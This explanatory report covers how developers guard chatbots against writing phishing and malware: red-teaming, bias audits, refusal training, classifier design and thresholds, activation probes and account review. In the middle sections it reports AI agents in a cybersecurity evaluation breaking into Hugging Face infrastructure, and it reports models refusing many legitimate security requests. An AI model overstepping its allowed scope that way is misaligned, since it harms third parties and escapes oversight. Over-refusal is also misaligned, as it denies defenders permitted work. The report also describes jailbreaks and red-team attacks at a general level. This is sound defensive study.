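# Red-teaming, bias auditing and content filters as safeguards against AI-written phishing and malware

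## What red-teaming, bias audits and content filters are meant to prevent

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, code, images or sound on request. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. A model that can draft business letters and program websites can also write fraudulent letters and viruses, so the companies that build these models try to keep criminals from using them for these purposes.

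Developers rely on several measures, including red-teaming, bias audits and content filters. Red-teaming means attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures before real attackers do. A bias audit systematically checks training data or outputs for differences between groups, languages or kinds of user. A content filter is an automated check, separate from the model, that blocks a request or an answer. Red-teaming and audits only find faults, so developers use content filters for blocking, along with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests.

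### Phishing and malware

A phishing message poses as one from a trusted sender to get someone to reveal information, send money or open a harmful file. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes two tactics. In one, a link leads to an imitation website where the victim enters a username and password, and sometimes the one-time code meant to protect the account. In the other, the message carries a malicious attachment.

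Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer without its owner's consent. CISA's *Malware, Phishing, and Ransomware* describes one type, ransomware, which blocks access to data or systems until the victim pays. Phishing messages are one way to deliver malware.

Phishing consists largely of writing messages, and a chatbot can write a fluent one, adapt it to each recipient and repeat this thousands of times. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites an academic study which found that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95 percent. That figure does not measure how convincing the messages are or how many more people would fall for them.

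AI systems can generate malicious code, disguise it from antivirus software and adapt it to particular targets, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce. Security researchers have also found experimental malware that generates new code while it runs by contacting an AI service. The AI provider can disable this malware by suspending the attacker's account.

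Judging a safeguard requires knowing the uplift, which is what a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. Bengio and colleagues judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the recent growth in phishing. They thought AI played a smaller role in the theft of data and passwords, where other causes probably mattered more. They also cautioned that a rise in recorded attacks can partly reflect better detection. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records through August, rates the evidence of cyberattacks and fraud involving AI as strong.

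The threat also changed during the year. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a cyberattack that was autonomous from start to finish. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, described one in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) report in *CyberDualEval* that the agents belonged to OpenAI and had been running in a cybersecurity evaluation.

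### From training data to live use

Safeguards can enter at four points: in the training data, during training, in testing before release, and in live use.

Before training a model on an enormous collection of text and code, developers can remove material they do not want it to learn from. Bengio and colleagues consider this effective against some unwanted abilities, more so for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Malware is difficult to filter because whether a document is harmful often depends on its context. For example, a manual that explains how viruses spread is also useful to people who write antivirus software. A bias audit at this stage checks which languages and groups are underrepresented in the data. It can also examine the work of the people who label the data. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large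 Language Models* that the labelers' judgments shape what a model learns to value.

The model is first trained to predict text. A later phase adjusts its behavior, often using people's ratings of its answers, and includes refusal training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a model that learns to decline to help with harmful illegal activities and to recognize attempts to produce malicious code or fraudulent content.

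Red-teamers play the attacker before a model is released, and some of them work outside the company. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research group METR among the organizations that have evaluated its models. Bias auditors compare a model's answers. Anthropic, for example, adds details such as gender, race or religion to questions about jobs and healthcare and checks the replies for bias.

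Those checks have little direct connection to phishing or malware, but they matter here because the safeguards themselves may work better for some users than for others. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce in their training data. An audit that compares languages can therefore find security weaknesses as well as unfair treatment.

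Once the model is in public use, content filters check requests and answers. Most modern filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort them into categories such as allowed and blocked. When a classifier at Anthropic detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions that steer the model's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether. Anthropic also runs red-team tests both before and after launch.

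Testing before release can change what a company blocks afterwards. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets its model operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company built new detection methods before the launch and gave itself the option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot for a short email reminding staff to change their passwords by Friday. The request is harmless, but the email will look a little like phishing because it mentions passwords, sets a deadline and is written on the employer's behalf.

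Months earlier, red-teamers may have tried similar requests to see whether the model would help someone impersonate an IT department. Auditors may have put the manager's request in English, Polish and Swahili, and checked whether the model helped each time. Both groups passed their findings to the people who train the model and tune the filters.

When the manager submits the request, a filter checks it and lets it through. The model, whose refusal training must tell reminders from frauds, writes the email, and another filter checks it before it appears on the screen. Red-teamers and auditors are not involved at this stage, so any fault they missed will recur for every user who makes a similar request.

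Users can sometimes tell which safeguard has stopped them. OpenAI has published examples of how its GPT-5.5 model handles a request for code to attack a known software flaw. In one version, the user sees a standard notice about a possible cybersecurity risk. In another, the model itself declines to write the attack and offers defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions of the software. The model does provide the code to a user with verified access, which loosens the safeguards for people whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked.

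### The dual-use problem

Many requests about malware are harder to judge than the password email. An analyst who has found malware on a hospital's network needs to know how it stays on a computer, which specialists call persistence, in order to remove it. An attacker could use the same information to build something similar. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Defensive Refusal Bias* and observe that the analyst and the attacker would type the same words. A request is called dual-use when its answer would help both attackers and defenders.

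Asking users to state their purpose does not solve the problem, because attackers can lie. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe two requests that asked for identical actions and differed only in their introductory wording. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues would rather developers consider the technical substance of a request: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow, how much a defender would gain, and how often legitimate users ask for such things.

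Others doubt that the content of a request can show whether it is harmful. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the premise that in the grey zone, the harm depends on who made the request and why. If so, the developer cannot tell from the persistence question alone whether an analyst or an attacker wrote it, and has to find out something about the user.

The content does carry some information, however. Saebo and colleagues divide work on a software flaw into explaining the flaw, writing a small demonstration that it is real, and writing a working attack. They treat explanations as safe and working attacks as risky. Demonstrations are disputed, so three security experts scored each one on a four-point scale for how close it came to a usable weapon. In pairwise comparisons, the experts' scores matched only about half the time, and in roughly one comparison in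 six the experts disagreed about whether a demonstration was safe or risky. A filter has to make a similar judgment automatically, often from little more than the text.

Some developers combine the two approaches. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use," such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic blocks both by default, but verified professionals can apply to have the dual-use blocks relaxed. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* puts malware analysis in a tier open to individuals as well as organizations, so the analyst in the example could apply.

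### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguards block, such as the manager's email if a filter mistook it for phishing. A false negative is a harmful request that the safeguards let through. Attackers try to cause false negatives with jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests. GAO reports that the US standards institute NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secure.

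False positives can outnumber correct blocks even when a filter is quite accurate, because most chatbot users are not criminals. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 950 harmful requests but also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, more than ten for every harmful one it stops. This is one reason not to treat a block as proof of guilt, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

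A stricter filter will usually miss fewer attacks and block more innocent users. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Five of them refused every risky request, but those five also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Blocking more innocent users does not always mean missing fewer attacks, however. Linder and colleagues note that a refusal system can block legitimate defenders and still let through attackers who hide their purpose.

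### Where people disagree

People view these measures differently mostly because they worry about different failures. Developers combine several safeguards, hoping that an attacker who gets past one will be stopped by another. OpenAI pairs refusal training with automated monitors, but concedes in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that such restrictions have created friction for people working in good faith. Testers put little faith in any safeguard until someone has seriously tried to break it. Auditors look for uneven performance, since an average can hide a language in which the model refuses less reliably, or a group of legitimate users whom the filters block more often.

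Security staff who protect computer networks complain that the safeguards hinder their work. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so its team switched to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The company added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Sceptics see a more basic problem, which is that attackers can make the same switch. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, where no provider can monitor them. In the sceptics' view, a filter on a commercial chatbot mainly stops attackers who do not bother to use another model.

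## The developers' case for blocking, and how content filters work

Developers of the strongest models concede that someone will get past their safeguards. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company still released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It argues that safeguards that sometimes fail can together make misuse slow and expensive, and that Anthropic and its partners can repair the worst weaknesses before criminals find them. It calls this approach defense in depth.

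The filters also let Anthropic sell a model it might otherwise have withheld. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above every other model and all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Hacker News (2026) described the launch as one model shipped as two products. Vetted defenders and operators of critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, while everyone else got Fable 5 with classifiers that check its inputs and outputs.

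OpenAI made a similar decision in September about GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated Critical for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model gets that rating if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a goal.

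OpenAI based the rating partly on tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more mixed result from Irregular, an outside security company. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target.

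OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the model's safeguards. It released Astra on September 3, after judging that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since shown how much the cyber safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, have to block. With the safeguards switched off, both models solved the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. Because the safeguards were off, the results in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

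### Why several imperfect layers can work

Adding another layer of protection helps only to the extent that it stops jailbreaks the existing layers miss. Suppose refusal training and a content filter each fail against one jailbreak in ten. If they fail independently, only one in a hundred gets past both, but if they fail against the same jailbreaks, one in ten still gets through and the filter adds nothing.

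In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic researchers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured what each layer of protection adds. They used a sample of prompts that people had written while trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model without any safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. That figure is low, probably because many of the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them through. Refusal training reduced the rate only to about 14%. Adding a filter on requests cut it to 2%, and adding a second filter on answers cut it to 0.5%.

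OpenAI tries to keep its layers of safeguards from sharing blind spots. For this reason, it trains the model's refusals on biological weapons separately from its classifiers.

Developers also count on harmful projects having many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly the rate their most successful tester achieved. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step of a ten-step project is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They offered the model only as an illustration, since real steps are not equally difficult and may not be independent.

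This reasoning suits malware better than phishing. Breaking into a company network may take dozens of answers, and a block at any point slows the attacker down, but a phishing email takes only one answer. The reasoning also fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked at the first step will probably work at the others. Developers therefore worry more about universal jailbreaks than about any single bad answer.

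Jailbreaks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, first normally and then with each of two jailbreaking techniques. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

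### Refusal training

Refusal training builds the first layer into the model itself. The developer gives the model many requests, some forbidden and some harmless, and rewards it for declining the forbidden ones and helping with the rest. This gradually changes the model's parameters, and the model usually behaves the same way with requests it has never seen.

Training models on single questions is no longer adequate, because they now carry out long tasks with software tools, and a harmful task may start with harmless steps. For Astra, OpenAI built simulated work environments from real cybersecurity sessions to teach the model to act safely as well as answer safely. OpenAI also trained Astra against other AI systems that write jailbreaks.

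On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 95% confidence intervals, 88.4 to 94.4 and 53.9 to 64.1, are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference. The choice of prompts explains some of it, because OpenAI's attacking systems had written them to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not simply have memorized that system's patterns.

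Both percentages measure refusal training alone, because OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the public product. In that product, the classifiers could still have blocked the 8.5% of jailbreaks that Astra did not refuse. The percentages also do not reflect ordinary use, in which few people attempt jailbreaks.

A high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses too readily. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the same family, declined 87.5% of these jailbreaks, but OpenAI noted that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. Astra, by contrast, refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors in OpenAI's tests.

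A developer cannot assume that its next model will refuse as reliably as the last one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), gives an example. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November and also rated Critical, was at first less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the decline plainly but says the company only partly repaired it.

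SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the same model before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its biology classifiers switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused them from the start. Although the case concerns biology, it is the clearest public example of one layer in a current model blocking requests that another let through.

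### How developers train a classifier

A content filter performs a simpler task than the model it protects. It reads a request or an answer and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. Because the filter is a separate system, a user who overcomes the model's refusals still has to get past the filter.

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers from a set of written rules, called a constitution, that lists both permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and common medications, and the restricted list includes purifying controlled chemicals. The permitted list matters because a classifier that learns only from forbidden examples tends to block the whole subject.

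A model without refusal training then writes many requests and answers for each rule, each labeled harmful or harmless. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreaking techniques, without changing their meaning, so the labels still apply. Another AI system invents new attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless conversations, which in this case came from paid contractors and not from Anthropic's customers.

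Finally, they train a small language model on the collection until its scores match the labels. When attackers change their methods or a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate a new collection, which is much quicker than gathering real examples of misuse.

Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so an answer filter that waited for the last word would either delay every answer or act too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier to estimate, at each word or word fragment, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system stops the answer partway.

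### Setting the threshold

The classifier gives a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. A lower threshold makes the filter stricter. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false positives they would accept. They allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals in real conversations with several turns, and set looser limits of 5% for single requests and for a test set that measures excessive refusals. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two filters and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within those limits.

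The limits have to be this tight because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. For example, if 100 out of 1,000,000 requests were harmful, a filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

If the developer raises the threshold so that the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others, it stops 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. It lets through nine more harmful requests than it did at the lower threshold, and blocks about 9,000 fewer harmless ones.

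Which setting is better depends on what those nine requests could do. If they would only add nine phishing emails to the many already being sent, the second setting looks preferable. If one of them could help shut down a hospital, a developer may prefer to accept the 9,000 complaints. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the developer needs a better classifier to reduce both.

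### What Constitutional Classifiers achieved

Anthropic's first prototype filter had a threshold too strict for a commercial product. More than 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version for actual use, with more permitted categories and smaller classifiers. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data. The model blocked 14% of them with refusal training alone and more than 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

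The two sets of results come from different systems. Human attackers tested the prototype, which refused nearly half of all requests, while the practical version went through an automated test. The average rise in refusals also understates the effect on people asking about chemistry, for whom the rise was more noticeable.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues replaced this design because testers had found ways to make a harmful request and its answer each look innocent when checked separately. The new filter, called the exchange classifier, checks the answer together with the request. It was harder to get past but cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of filters.

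To reduce the computing required, the developers first run all traffic through a classifier that uses less of it. This classifier passes anything suspicious to the better one, which makes the decision. The first classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little extra computing and the user never notices. In the developers' tests, it passed on about 10% of the traffic.

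### Classifiers that read the model's activations

Another check, which requires even less computation, uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. These numbers represent what the model has read and what it is about to write. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. It calculates the probability of harm as p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

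The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training a probe is harder than the formula suggests because each label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score the answer while the model is still writing it. Two answers may share a harmless first paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a harm score of 50% on the shared paragraph. The researchers changed the training to penalize the probe only lightly for rating such an opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm. They also averaged the scores over 16 word fragments so that a single odd reading would not stop an answer.

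The probe missed roughly 1.4% of the harmful exchanges in a set of about 7,000 from earlier attacks. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Because the two made different mistakes, combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers.

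In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the separate classifier. The decision then depends on both scores, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, counting a jailbreak as serious if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
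|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, reading request and answer separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a separate classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the best supported of these results. If the older filters still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add less than 1%. The jailbreak figures rest on very few cases: 13 for the older filters, then two, five and one for the newer designs. They support the claim that the newer designs are stronger than the old one, but there are too few cases to rank the newer designs. Expert attackers outside the paid testing program also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort. About 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal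 jailbreaks.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran in the background on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, it would block 500 of every million requests, fewer than either filter in the invented example, and some of those blocks would be correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare the rate with the 0.38% of the year before. But when they measured the older design themselves, its rate was already down to 0.073%, so the new techniques cannot account for most of the improvement.

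All these experiments concerned weapons of mass destruction, so their refusal rates should not be applied to cybersecurity. A filter against malware has a harder task because programmers often ask chatbots about security flaws, while few people ask about nerve agents.

OpenAI uses activations differently. When the pattern suggests that Astra may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check looks at the content. The system blocks the answer if the check finds it harmful and otherwise resumes the text. OpenAI reserves this method for higher-risk uses. It has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

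OpenAI runs a two-stage monitor on all conversations. A fast classifier detects only whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then identifies which kind of threat, if any, the answer belongs to. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreaks rather than topics. Because OpenAI's first stage screens by topic, a legitimate security question will nearly always receive the closer inspection.

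### Stricter rules for some accounts, and later review

Filters that check one conversation at a time can miss a project split into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI's description of the threat includes users who combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into an attack. The remaining layers therefore deal with the user's behavior over a longer period.

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious set of refusals, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents this as a way to cover a broader range of dual-use requests without changing the rules for everyone. Under the cautious setting, the model declines most of the dual-use work it would do for an ordinary customer. The monitors also check more of the account's activity so they can connect requests made at different times.

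This partly answers the base-rate problem. If harmful requests are 100 times as common among flagged accounts as among all users, a strict filter on those accounts wrongly blocks far fewer requests for each attack it stops. But this works only if the right accounts are flagged, and a security researcher who regularly studies attacks can look much like someone preparing one to an automated system.

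Accounts that pass a certain level of risk later go to a slower, more thorough automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. SC Media reported that OpenAI considers severity, repeated behavior and its legal obligations. The company may then add monitoring, tighten the filters, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so that one customer's misuse does not get the whole business blocked.

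When a review happens after the model answers, the user already has the answer. The review can still stop a long campaign, and it makes each failed attempt riskier for an attacker who needs the account. It deters someone who wants only one phishing email much less. OpenAI describes action against accounts as a coarse tool for a dual-use field.

### What Anthropic's cyber classifiers block

Somebody has to decide what a classifier should block, however good it is. For Fable 5, Anthropic has published an unusually detailed list of four categories, which ranks requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

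| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing, improving or debugging malware; phishing that delivers malware; evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (simulated break-ins); writing code that exploits a flaw; persistence on a computer | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
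| Benign use | Secure programming; analyzing logs; taking malware apart to study it; security training for staff | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic acknowledges that some of the activities it prohibits have legitimate uses. Defenders, for instance, regularly test whether their own antivirus software can be evaded. Anthropic still prohibits such requests because the possible harm is great and attackers often use the same methods.

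Some requests fit more than one row. The hospital analyst's question belongs partly to the study of malware (benign) and partly to persistence (high-risk dual use). The classifier has to assign it to one, and the wording of the question may determine which.

Anthropic applies the idea of uplift to software flaws. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, since defenders need to know about them and attackers gain little that is new. It tries to stop the model from finding flaws that only the strongest model or a top expert could find. This boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so a request blocked now could be allowed within a few months.

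The list covers only some phishing. It prohibits messages that deliver malware, including text messages. Fraud and scams with no malware or other cyber element, such as a fake invoice that asks an accountant to transfer money, are outside the scope of these classifiers. Messages that steal passwords are harder to place, because the list puts the theft of login details under high-risk dual use but excludes social engineering without a "cyber context." Anthropic says that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects, but doesn't specify which. A good result for the cyber classifiers is therefore not evidence that Fable 5 refuses to write ordinary scams.

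### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers still block a harmful request that has been made to look slightly safer than it is. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It knew that the false positives would frustrate users, but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public.

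The margin also affects how seriously Anthropic takes a jailbreak. The company regards a jailbreak as minor if it only unlocks something inside the margin, because the request was probably harmless. It takes a jailbreak that unlocks one dangerous behavior more seriously, and a universal jailbreak most seriously. Anthropic rated all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor, including the one that led the US government to impose export controls and Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks.

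The government's reaction suggests that not everyone will accept a developer's own view of what is minor. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools scores zero, regardless of the other measures. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to reveal a famous software flaw would have been rated severe before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score zero today.

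Anthropic has both widened and narrowed the margin after release. It responded to the June jailbreak with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. In biology, it narrowed the margin by changing its classifiers to block many fewer harmless questions than they did at launch.

### Falling back to a weaker model

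When classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the system can notify the user and send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of refusing it. A programmer whose harmless question is blocked by mistake then gets a somewhat weaker answer, which makes a wide safety margin easier to accept. This fallback is not enough for security professionals who need the stronger model for the work that the classifiers block, but in some cases they can apply for verified access.

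SecurityWeek reported at launch that at least 95% of sessions ran without any fallback, so up to 5% were affected. This figure is not comparable with the refusal rates for Constitutional Classifiers, because a session can contain many requests and the classifiers also cover biology and other subjects. It also predates the stricter classifier of late June. Even so, it suggests that guarding a model with advanced cyber abilities interrupts many more people than one would expect from the 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' study.

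The fallback makes most sense for attacks that only the strongest model can carry out. If Opus 4.8 cannot find an obscure browser flaw, sending it the request removes the danger even if it tries to help. But weaker models write persuasive emails well, so when a phishing request reaches Opus 4.8, nearly all the protection comes from that model's own refusal training and filters.

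## The case for adversarial testing, and doubts about what it proves

Developers can test a safeguard on examples they wrote, but criminals will not keep to those examples. Red-teaming is meant to find the attacks that developers did not anticipate, and supporters consider it the most realistic test available. Critics accept that it finds faults, but doubt that a model is safe just because a red team failed to break it.

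### From war games to chatbots

The term "red-teaming" comes from military training. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red teams, hoping that people assigned to disagree would notice what others had overlooked.

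The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as attackers against its classified systems. In the 1990s, organizations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Later red teams also tried to enter buildings and to fool employees with phishing messages, because a real intruder might do either.

Few people in AI used the term "red-teaming" before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON held what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, in which visitors attacked models from several companies. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, mentioned red-teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The paper also notes that such public events leave little time for anything difficult, because each visitor could complete only one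 task and tasks of this kind took about 30 to 50 minutes.

### How an exercise works

A red team testing whether a new chatbot would help criminals first has to choose which harms to look for. Microsoft's team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, starts with the damage someone could do and works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that this produces more useful findings than starting with a favorite method of attack. The team asks what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model with only rudimentary knowledge of computer security may not need a malware test at all. A model also needs more attention when it summarizes patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

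The company then chooses the attackers. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied, these were hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, or other language models. Experts usually get more time, and in two cases they tested for six or seven months before release. Crowds in theory bring more variety, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to subjects where they had already found it easy to get a bad answer, so the difficult subjects may have gone untested.

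Microsoft's testers have found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and real criminals prefer them. The testers also attack the whole product, not only the AI model. In one case the weak point was outdated video software, which an attacker could have used to reach the company's internal systems.

In another test, closer to phishing, Microsoft's team got past a leading model's refusals and connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation with its victim. The test showed that such a system could be built from readily available parts, but it did not measure how many people would fall for it.

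Automation lets a team try far more attacks than people could type. PyRIT, a free tool from Microsoft, writes variations of a request, sends them to the model and scores the replies. It can also repeat the same request many times, which matters because a model may refuse once and comply the next time.

Language models can grade red-teaming results well enough when the question is simple, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider them less reliable in specialized fields such as cybersecurity. A model may comply with a request for malware but produce code that does not work, and it can take an expert to notice.

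The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a forbidden answer. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, and they recommend running the test several times to get an approximate value. They also warn against comparing rates across applications, because the result depends heavily on whether the attacks suited the application.

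The last steps are repair and retesting. At Microsoft, the red team only reports the faults, and the people who build the product fix them. The testers then try new attacks and repeat the ones that worked before, which shows whether the repair worked and whether a later update has undone it. The team should also rerun a set of harmless requests to check that the model still answers them, since the easiest way to stop a model from writing malware is to make it refuse everything that mentions security. Microsoft took its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair before release.

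Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, in which every model gets the same fixed set of questions. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Red-teaming takes much more human effort but can reveal new harms, which may then go into the next benchmark.

### Turning failures into a detector

A list of successful attacks does not protect anyone until the developer uses it. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *BlueCodeAgent*, automated this step for requests to write malicious code. One AI system reworks obviously malicious requests until they get past a target model. The researchers put some of the resulting requests in a library for their detector and kept others to test it.

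For each new request, the detector finds the three most similar entries in the library, and a language model condenses them into a few specific rules that the detector uses to judge the request. This worked better than a general instruction not to write malicious code, probably because models have trouble applying broad instructions to unfamiliar cases.

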